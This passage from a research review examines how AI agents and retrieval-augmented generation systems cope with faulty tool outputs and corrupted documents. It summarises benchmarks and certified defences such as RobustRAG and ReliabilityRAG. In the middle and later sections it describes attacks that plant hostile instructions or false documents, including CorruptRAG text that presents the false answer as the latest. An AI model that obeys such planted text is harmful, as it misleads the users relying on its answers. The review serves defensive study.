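| One attempt | 89% | 16.9 seconds |
| A fresh second attempt, without seeing the first answer | 100% | 35.9 seconds |
| A second run told to check the first answer against the data | 90% | 33.6 seconds |
| The same, with a checklist of likely errors for both runs | 97% | 39.8 seconds |

The plain second attempt did at least as well as the explicit checks. Its apparent lead may not be real, because the automatic scoring sometimes marked correct answers wrong. On a separate set of 20 tasks, the run told to check the first answer scored 80% under automatic scoring but 100% when people marked it, the same as the plain second attempt.

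A second attempt works here because the fault does not recur. The agent gets the correct result by repeating its query, without needing to suspect a fault or know how to handle one. This is a reasonable model of a brief network fault but a poor one of a wrapper that drops the same field on every call.

Tao and Yin therefore ran 1,572 trials in which the software could also alter later results, with a probability of 25% to 100% for each suitable query. In 101 trials, the agent gathered new evidence but still gave the wrong answer that the fault had introduced. In 78 of these, every relevant check returned altered data. The other 23 each included at least one unaltered result, but the researchers' software found the correct answer in such a result in only one trial. The agents' checks therefore seldom gave them good evidence that they could have ignored.

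A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the evidence, using 24 questions about three public tables of penguins, cars and bicycle rentals. For each question, Claude Haiku 4.5 received a query result, such as an average, that stated the value three times, once as a number and twice as text. When all three were correct, the agent answered all 24 questions correctly. It still got 20 right when the software changed only one of the three, but none when all three showed the same wrong value.

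Each of those 24 failures then went to a second stage, in which the agent either started afresh or reviewed its earlier work. It received a new result for the same query and went through each version of the test twice:

| Evidence in the second stage | Fresh attempt | Review of the earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48 of 48 right | 47 of 48 right |
| All three forms wrong | 0 of 48 right | 0 of 48 right |

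The agents that failed could still have found the correct answer. The software altered only the query for that figure, so an agent could have read the original rows, or checked an average by asking for the sum and the count and dividing the sum by the count. For example, if a tool reports an average weight of 5,250 grams for ten penguins, but their weights add up to 42,000 grams, the true average is 4,200 grams. The instructions warned that tool outputs might be inaccurate, but no agent that received the wrong evidence successfully ran a different query. They accepted the repeated figure, and two of the 96 answers contained a new error because the agent had converted the units twice.

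The test was artificial in that the researchers chose the first query and supplied the repeated one, which may have discouraged the agents from looking further. The result still shows that getting a matching answer from the same query to the same tool is weak evidence that the first answer was correct.

Tao and Yin distinguish three degrees of independence. A check can avoid copying the earlier result, obtain its evidence through a new action, or use a different underlying source, such as another company's records. They counted a check if it met the first two conditions. None of the 133 tasks they originally built offered a different source, so the benchmark can't measure how well agents would use one.

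### When the table itself is wrong

In ToxicBench, an agent can always recover the correct information by reading the original rows. But an agent given a faulty table can analyse it correctly and still reach a wrong answer.

*RADAR*, a 2025 benchmark by Gu, Zhang and colleagues, tests whether models account for faults in data without being reminded to. It inserts faults such as missing values, outliers and inconsistent formats into tables of real data. Models that did fairly well on the clean tables did much worse on the faulty ones.

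Range and consistency checks on the table can catch many of these faults, but not plausible errors. If a clerk types $450,000 for a store that took in $380,000, only a source outside the table, such as the store's bank deposits, would show the error.

### Whether newer models do better

The evidence on stronger models is mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost much less accuracy in ToxicBench than GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model. In ToolBench-X, Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.419 with extended reasoning and 0.372 without it. But in Kraishan's experiment, the reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely than their ordinary counterparts to treat a fault as a problem. They were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action, and they recovered about equally often. The experiment's three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and the difference in detection was clear only for Qwen3.

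None of these studies tested the most capable models available in late 2026, which may catch many of the faults described here. A better model would be more likely to divide the sum by the count, or to check why a search returned exactly 1,000 entries. It still could not report a genome's contamination score if the wrapper had removed the score and no other tool supplied it.

### Checks in code outside the agent

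Software that sits between the agent and its tools can test every result, whether or not the agent detects a problem. How much this helps depends on the type of fault. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) built a workbench that records an agent's run, repeats it with one tool response altered, and then repeats it again with a proposed fix. They tested five agents on 120 scenarios. Two used Gemini, and the others used DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini.

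On average, the agents handled between 8.6 and 10 out of 10 scenarios correctly when a tool timed out, returned an error, denied access or changed its format. The averages fell to between 4.2 and 5.2 when the data were outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. One task asked for India's current population, and the altered tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion instead of a recent one of about 1.43 billion. Three of the five agents reported the old figure as current, although the tool's response included the year.

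Mazumder and Lia then added fixes in code around the Llama agent, the weakest of the five. Automatically repeating failed calls raised its score on time-outs from 3 to 10 out of 10. Code that handled the format of results raised its score on empty responses from 1 to 4, and all the fixes together raised it to 7. But its score on outdated data stayed at 3 or 4 whichever fixes they added, and its scores on contradictory and irrelevant data barely improved. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data scenarios themselves and advise treating these findings as a hypothesis.

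Code can catch outdated data, but these fixes did not test for age. A rule that rejects any population figure more than three years old would have caught the 2011 census data. Someone has to write that rule, and a different one for share prices, which can be out of date within seconds. The protocol's schemas do not set such limits by themselves.

Recovering from an error also does not guarantee that the agent finishes its task. In *ToolMisuseBench*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) tested three scripted programs, with no language model, on 1,000 tasks. Adding code to repair badly formed requests raised the recovery rate for time-outs and changed formats from zero to about 0.50, but overall success stayed at 0.25. The repairs could not fix denied access or limits on the number of requests, and even on the tasks with time-outs, success rose only from 0.499 to 0.502.

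Checking with code is clearly faster than having an agent check. In ToxicBench, a second run by the agent added 17 to 23 seconds to a 17-second task. Code that looks up one row to see whether Store A really took in $450,000 would normally need a small fraction of a second, although none of these studies timed such a check. A code check also runs on every call, whereas an agent has to decide to make one.

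Unlike a fixed program, an agent can devise a check for a question nobody anticipated. A program that compares a store's revenue with its row in the table is useless when the next user asks about a clinical trial. Coded checks are therefore probably most useful for the tools an agent calls most often and for results that would do serious harm if wrong.

Code and the agent can also divide the work. The results with hints in ToolBench-X suggest that agents often recover once they know what is wrong, and for some faults code can provide that information. If a database reports how many entries match a search, the wrapper can compare that total with the number of entries it received, much as the hospital software described earlier counts the images in a scan. It can then attach a note that the list contains 1,000 of 61,000 entries, and the agent can narrow the search or tell the biologist that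 the list is incomplete.

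## Retrieval: experiments with wrong and conflicting documents

Some tools return documents instead of a single figure. For example, an assistant that searches a company's files to find out how much parental leave the company offers might get the current handbook, last year's handbook and an email that misquotes both. The assistant could compare these documents and see that they contradict each other, which it couldn't do with a single wrong figure.

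Retrieval-augmented generation means answering a question with a language model that first receives documents from a search. A typical system works in four steps:

1. Before any questions arrive, software divides the documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The software turns the user's question into a vector in the same way.
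3. It retrieves the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, often five or ten of them.
4. It puts the question and the passages into one prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

The search measures how closely a passage matches the question, not whether the passage is true. A passage that states 12 weeks of leave and one that states 16 would match about equally well.

A system can compare a passage with the other passages, or with what the model learned in training. As with the broken calculator, the second comparison works only for facts the model already knows, which rules out most company handbooks. The model's knowledge may also be out of date, and it isn't fully independent of the search results, because a false web page that turns up in a search may also have been in the training data.

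### False documents against the model's own knowledge

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, tested how well models resist documents that contradict what they know. The benchmark starts from 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, each rewritten as a short reference article that states the correct answer. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote 12 corrupted versions of each article, using four kinds of corruption at three levels of severity:

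- a factual error replaces the correct answer with a wrong one
- a contradiction adds a statement that a different answer is correct
- a typing error changes a number but leaves the letter of the correct answer, such as "C", intact
- off-topic text adds irrelevant sentences

Five models answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions, for a total of 52,500 answers. Whenever the models had documents, the search returned five articles. In each of 12 conditions, all five articles had the same kind and severity of corruption, so the model had no clean article to compare them with.

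| Articles retrieved | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Clean | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Off-topic text | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Typing errors | 92.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
| Contradictions | 51.0% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
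| Factual errors | 52.2% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| Any version | 82.4% | 95.0% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, gained 56 percentage points from clean articles. When the articles contained factual errors, it scored 27.2%, barely more than the 25% it would get by guessing. Scores with clean articles are high because each article states the answer to an exam question, so the model only has to copy it.

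A model's accuracy without documents did not predict how well it resisted false ones. Qwen3-32B did better than Claude Opus 4.6 with no articles, but scored 45 points lower than Claude when the articles contained factual errors. On at least 53% of the questions, Qwen answered correctly without the articles but incorrectly after reading them. It had the knowledge to reject these articles but did not use it, much as the original MCAS did not read the second sensor available to it.

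Opus scored only 4 points lower with false articles than with none. Clean articles raised its score to 99.7%, so it was not simply ignoring the articles. It seems to have relied on them mainly when it could not answer the question without them.

In the last row of the table, the search could return any version of an article. About 79% of the retrieved articles were corrupted, yet every model did much better than with factual errors alone, partly because many corrupted articles still gave the right letter. If the four kinds of corruption came up equally often, about 60% of the articles gave only the right letter and about 20% gave only a wrong one. A simple vote among the articles would then usually have been right, but Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B still scored slightly lower than they did with no articles.

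The benchmark is artificial in ways that affect the scores. One model wrote all the corrupted articles, and two of the five models tested come from the same company. The prompt was neutral and did not warn that the articles might be wrong. The exam questions were probably in the models' training data, which makes false articles easier to reject than false statements about a private company or last week's news. The five did not include the most capable models of late 2026, which may be better at rejecting false articles.

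*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) defines a robust system by what the model already knows. A model that knows the answer should give it correctly whatever document it is shown, and one that doesn't should answer from a correct document or say that the answer is not available. The researchers wrote 48,322 questions about roughly 400 documents on finance, economics and policy, then altered the questions and the documents. Models of every size had the most trouble with altered documents.

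### Answering from each document separately

An ordinary system gives the model all the passages at once, so a single passage can change how the model treats the others, for example by stating that they are out of date. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer from each passage, or small group of passages, separately.

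Suppose a user asks when a museum opened, and nine of the ten retrieved passages give 1998 while one gives 2004. The model answers the question ten times, using one passage each time. A program extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards the rare keywords. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. Because the program counts answers, the false passage adds only one to the count for "2004", even if it repeats the date a hundred times.

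A second version of RobustRAG works as the model writes each word. It combines the next-word probabilities that the model computes from each passage separately. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, one passage can shift the combined figure only by a limited amount.

These limits make it possible to certify an answer, which means proving that it would stay correct whatever one corrupt passage out of ten contained. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions from news quizzes, RobustRAG was right 71% of the time without an attack, compared with 69% for an undefended system. Xiang and colleagues could certify 38% of RobustRAG's answers and none of the undefended system's. In practice, RobustRAG cut the success rate of attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

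Reducing passages to keywords loses much of their meaning, which matters little for a date but a great deal for a longer answer.

### The largest consistent set

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, keep whole documents and try to remove the corrupt ones. Their method has five steps:

1. The search returns documents in ranked order.
2. The model answers the question from each document alone. The software drops any document that yields "I don't know".
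3. A smaller language model compares every pair of answers. If it puts the chance of a contradiction at 50% or more, the software links the two documents.
4. The software finds the largest set of documents with no links between them. If several sets are equally large, it picks the one with the highest-ranked documents.
5. The model answers the question again, using only the documents in that set.

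Suppose a search about the museum returns five documents. Documents 1, 2 and 4 correctly say 1998, while 3 and 5 falsely say 2004. The test links each true document to each false one, which makes six links. The largest set with no links between its documents is {1, 2, 4}, so the model answers "1998".

The test can also make mistakes. If document 4 says the museum opened "in the late 1990s", the test might wrongly link it to document 1. Every set of three documents then contains a link, and three sets of two are tied for the largest set without one: {1, 2}, {2, 4} and {3, 5}. The software picks {1, 2} because it contains the two highest-ranked documents, so the answer is still right.

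Search rank can also break a tie the wrong way. Suppose the false documents had been 1 and 3, and the test had wrongly linked documents 4 and 5. The tied sets would be {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 5}, and the software would pick the two false documents.

Checking every set of documents takes 32 steps for five documents and about a million for 20, which a computer can do in milliseconds. Most of the extra computation comes from having the language model write an answer for each document.

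### What the proof guarantees

Let k be the number of documents and m the number of sound ones. Let ε₁ be the chance that the test finds a contradiction between two sound documents' answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between a sound and a corrupt document's answers. The proof requires that at most a fifth of the documents are corrupt, and that

ε₁ < μ / m

ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em),

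where e is about 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and 1/2, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. If k is large enough, the chance that the selected set includes a corrupt document then falls exponentially as k grows.

With ten documents, two of them corrupt, μ at 1/4 and δ close to zero, the test can wrongly report a contradiction between sound documents at most about 3% of the time and miss a real one at most about 23% of the time. With 50 documents, ten of them corrupt, the limit on wrongly reported contradictions falls to 0.6%, because more sound documents make more pairs, and each wrongly reported contradiction can split up the true set.

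It is hard to tell whether real tests meet these limits. Shen and colleagues' model for finding contradictions is right about 91% of the time on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These figures combine several kinds of mistake, so they do not give ε₁ or ε₂.

The main guarantee doesn't cover the museum example, because two of the five documents are corrupt, which is more than a fifth. A separate result covers it only if the contradiction test never makes a mistake. The method then selects exactly the sound documents, as long as fewer than half of all the documents are corrupt.

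In these proofs, a document is sound if the attacker has not altered it. The proofs treat sound documents as generally agreeing with one another, but a sound document can still be wrong.

### Results under attack

Shen and colleagues planted hostile instructions in one of ten documents, ranked either first or last. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on RealtimeQA and on a task of writing short biographies, which another model scored out of 100.

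| Method | News questions: no attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 | Biographies: no attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% | 64% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG lost almost no performance, whereas RobustRAG lost 20 points on the biographies. Attacks that used false statements gave similar results to attacks that used hostile instructions. The method can catch some hostile instructions because the attacker wants a particular answer, which usually contradicts the other answers.

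For larger searches, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random pairs from 50 documents, favouring the higher-ranked ones, and apply the same method to the 20 resulting answers. They report decent accuracy even with 40% of the documents corrupted. However, they corrupted the lowest-ranked documents first. Each document's chance of selection is 0.9 times that of the one above it, so the bottom 20 documents account for only about 4% of the draws. The test therefore measures the benefit of ignoring low-ranked documents more than the method's resistance to a large minority of false ones.

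### Two guarantees from 2026

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the documents' vectors instead of written answers. With eight documents, the method forms all 56 possible groups of three and gives each group a vector. It picks the group whose vector is closest to most of the others, then passes a weighted average of that group's three document vectors to the language model.

The guarantee limits how far corrupt documents can move the selected vector. It does not ensure that the answer will be correct, and the limit can be loose. For one model and dataset, the limit averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, and two vectors 90 degrees apart have no similarity.

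The proof also requires more than half of the groups to contain no corrupt document. If one of the eight documents is corrupt, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, but if two are corrupt, only 20 are. The guarantee at this setting therefore covers only one corrupt document, whereas a simple vote could tolerate three.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate, smaller model to measure each document's influence. This model reads the question alone and then with each document, and the software records how the model's internal numbers change. The software subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the topic, and discards documents whose remaining change is far from the majority's. It passes at most half of the documents, rounded up, to the main language model.

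Quan and colleagues prove that no corrupt document gets through if fewer than half the documents are corrupt and the corrupt documents' changes differ enough from the true documents' changes. The second condition is hard to check in use because nobody knows in advance which documents are corrupt. It can fail even when fewer than half are. With four corrupt documents out of ten, attacks succeeded more often than the system answered correctly.

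| Method | What the proof protects | Corrupt documents allowed | Main extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | The answers to particular questions | Usually tested with 1 in 10 | An answer for each passage or group |
| ReliabilityRAG | The choice of documents, with high probability | Up to a fifth | An answer for each document, and a test for each pair |
| PRA-RAG | How far the selected vector can move | 1 in 8 at the tested setting | Comparisons between 56 groups |
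| RAGSentinel | The choice of documents | Fewer than half, if their changes stand out | One pass of a small model per document, plus one |

The methods from 2026 are faster than RobustRAG. In tests by Tan and colleagues, PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question and RobustRAG took about 27. Quan and colleagues report that RAGSentinel took about 1 second, a third of the time RobustRAG took on their equipment.

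Both methods can reduce accuracy when there is no attack. With Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG reduced accuracy on one set of questions from 67% to 53%, but by only 1 point with Mistral-7B. RAGSentinel reduced accuracy by 7 to 15 points with Llama 3.1 8B. Discarding half of the documents probably explains much of this, because the answer is sometimes in only one or two of them.

In return, attacks rarely succeeded. On the questions where RAGSentinel lost 7 points of accuracy, it cut the success rate of one common attack from 38% to 3%. A company that lets outsiders add documents may find this worthwhile. In a well-controlled archive where attacks are rare, the lost accuracy could easily do more harm than the attacks RAGSentinel prevents.

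### When agreeing documents share a source

All four methods favour the majority, so they depend on false documents being in the minority. One mistake can appear in many documents, so a limit on the number of corrupt documents is not the same as a limit on the number of mistakes.

Suppose a news agency reports that a museum opened in 2004, and six websites reprint the story. The museum, the city council, a local historian and a guidebook writer each checked the date separately, and their pages give 1998. If the search returns all ten pages, ReliabilityRAG will keep the six reprints and discard the four correct pages. The reprints amount to one source, since they are either all right or all wrong, so counting by source would favor 1998 by four to one.

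Whether language models recognise copies seems to depend on whether the documents conflict. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked four small models 1,900 questions about invented events, so the models could not already know the answers. Adding exact copies or paraphrases of a document did not significantly change accuracy. Adding documents of other kinds, such as a blog post alongside a news story, improved it by 17% to 47%.

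The documents in that experiment did not contradict each other. When documents contradict a model's initial answer, paraphrases of one document can change that answer more often than different documents do. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its answer in 67.6% of cases when given different documents, and in 76.5% when given paraphrases of a single one. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repeating a claim could reverse a model's preference for one source over another. Changing the prompt did not sufficiently correct this, but additional training did.

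Variety doesn't prove that documents are independent either. The different documents that helped in the experiment by Ross and colleagues all described the same invented facts. Someone who wants to spread a false claim can ask a language model to write it up as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry.

A model's confidence does not reliably show whether a wrong input has misled it. In one experiment in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a single unattributed line stating a wrong answer changed a model's answer in 91.6% of cases. Across all the harmful changes, the models gave their new wrong answers an average probability of 92%.

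### How common false majorities are on the web

In the experiments on defences, the researchers planted the false documents themselves, often just one for every ten documents in total. These experiments do not show how often a real search returns more false documents than true ones.

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) gives a rough idea of the quality of real search results. The researchers retrieved the top ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions and had a language model compare the pages with known answers. It judged about 52% of the pages correct. The other 48% may include pages that don't contain the answer as well as pages that get it wrong. Either way, a vote that assumes most retrieved pages support the right answer has little margin for error. To imitate content farms, the researchers also had a model write 20 new pages per question, some by rewriting existing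 search results. A rewritten page looks like another source but contains no new evidence.

Even one bad page can be enough to cause a wrong answer. Xiang and colleagues mention that Google's AI Overview suggested putting glue on pizza, which they attribute to unreliable content on web pages.

Software that detects machine-written pages also makes mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, when capable language models were not yet available, so every flag was a false alarm. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, compared with the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were independent.

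The two detectors tended to succeed on the same machine-written examples, so they will also tend to miss the same pages. Requiring both to flag a page is therefore a good way to avoid false alarms, but adding a second detector is less effective for catching more machine-written pages. Counting machine-written pages also cannot replace finding out where each page got its information, because a machine-written page may be true and six people can copy the same mistake by hand.

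A search system can do some of this automatically by grouping pages with nearly identical text and giving each group one vote. This would catch the six reprints of the agency story. It would miss paraphrases, but an unusual mistake shared by several pages, such as the same misspelt name, suggests that they have a common source.

### When only one document is right

A correct document can be in the minority even when no document was copied from another. For example, after a company changes its parental leave policy, one new handbook may contradict years of old emails.

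*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from 568 invented facts about companies, such as how far a shop had reduced its food waste. For each question, the model receives one correct document mixed with false, outdated and irrelevant ones. The outdated documents were correct when they were written, six months to three years earlier, and contain no statement that they are old. The model does not receive the documents' dates, although some documents mention a date in the text.

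Voting does not help when one document is correct, one is false and one is outdated, because all three contradict each other. ReliabilityRAG would find three sets of one document each and pick whichever ranked highest in the search.

Li and colleagues' method asks the model whether each document contains enough information to answer the question. As the model writes each word, the method favours documents that appear sufficient and lead to a confident prediction. It did best in 28 of 30 comparisons with other methods, with the largest gains on this benchmark. But an outdated document also contains a complete and confident answer. Some of the gain may come from hedges in the false documents, such as "pretty sure" and "last I heard". A false document without such hedges would be harder to detect.

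### What dates and origins can add

A publication date gives the system information that the competing claims don't contain. If the user asks for the current leave policy, a handbook from last month should outweigh five emails from two years ago. But a newer page is not necessarily a better source for a fact that doesn't change, such as the year a museum opened.

Dates can also be false. Tan and colleagues tested an attack called CorruptRAG, which inserts text that describes the correct answer as outdated and presents a false one as the latest. A website can put today's date on an old article. The date a search engine first found a page is harder to forge, but it does not show how old the information already was.

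Researchers disagree about how far to trust signals such as search rank and dates. Xiang and colleagues treat both as unreliable because an attacker can manipulate them. Shen and colleagues rely on rank, arguing that search engines have spent more than two decades defending it against manipulation. Their argument is reasonable for the open web but weaker for a company's own files, where rank may reflect only how closely a passage matches the question, and an attacker can write a passage to match it.

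Knowing where a claim originated can help more than checking one more source. The current handbook is the authority on parental leave, even if many emails contradict it, and the airline's own site is the authority on its fares. Someone has to decide in advance which source is authoritative for which facts. Putting these rules in code is safer than leaving them to the model, because *Whose Facts Win?* found that models' stated preferences among sources often don't match the sources they follow.

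The search also has to return the original source. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) found that search models consistently miss some relevant documents. In a difficult test, a model had to use the description of one subject, such as Romanesque architecture, to find a related one, such as a particular church, among 800 candidates. Contriever, a widely used search model, put the right document in its top 50 only about 11% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Other models did considerably better, and adding background information to the documents that were hardest to find improved the results. But if the search misses the museum's own page, none of the defences can compare the six reprints with it.
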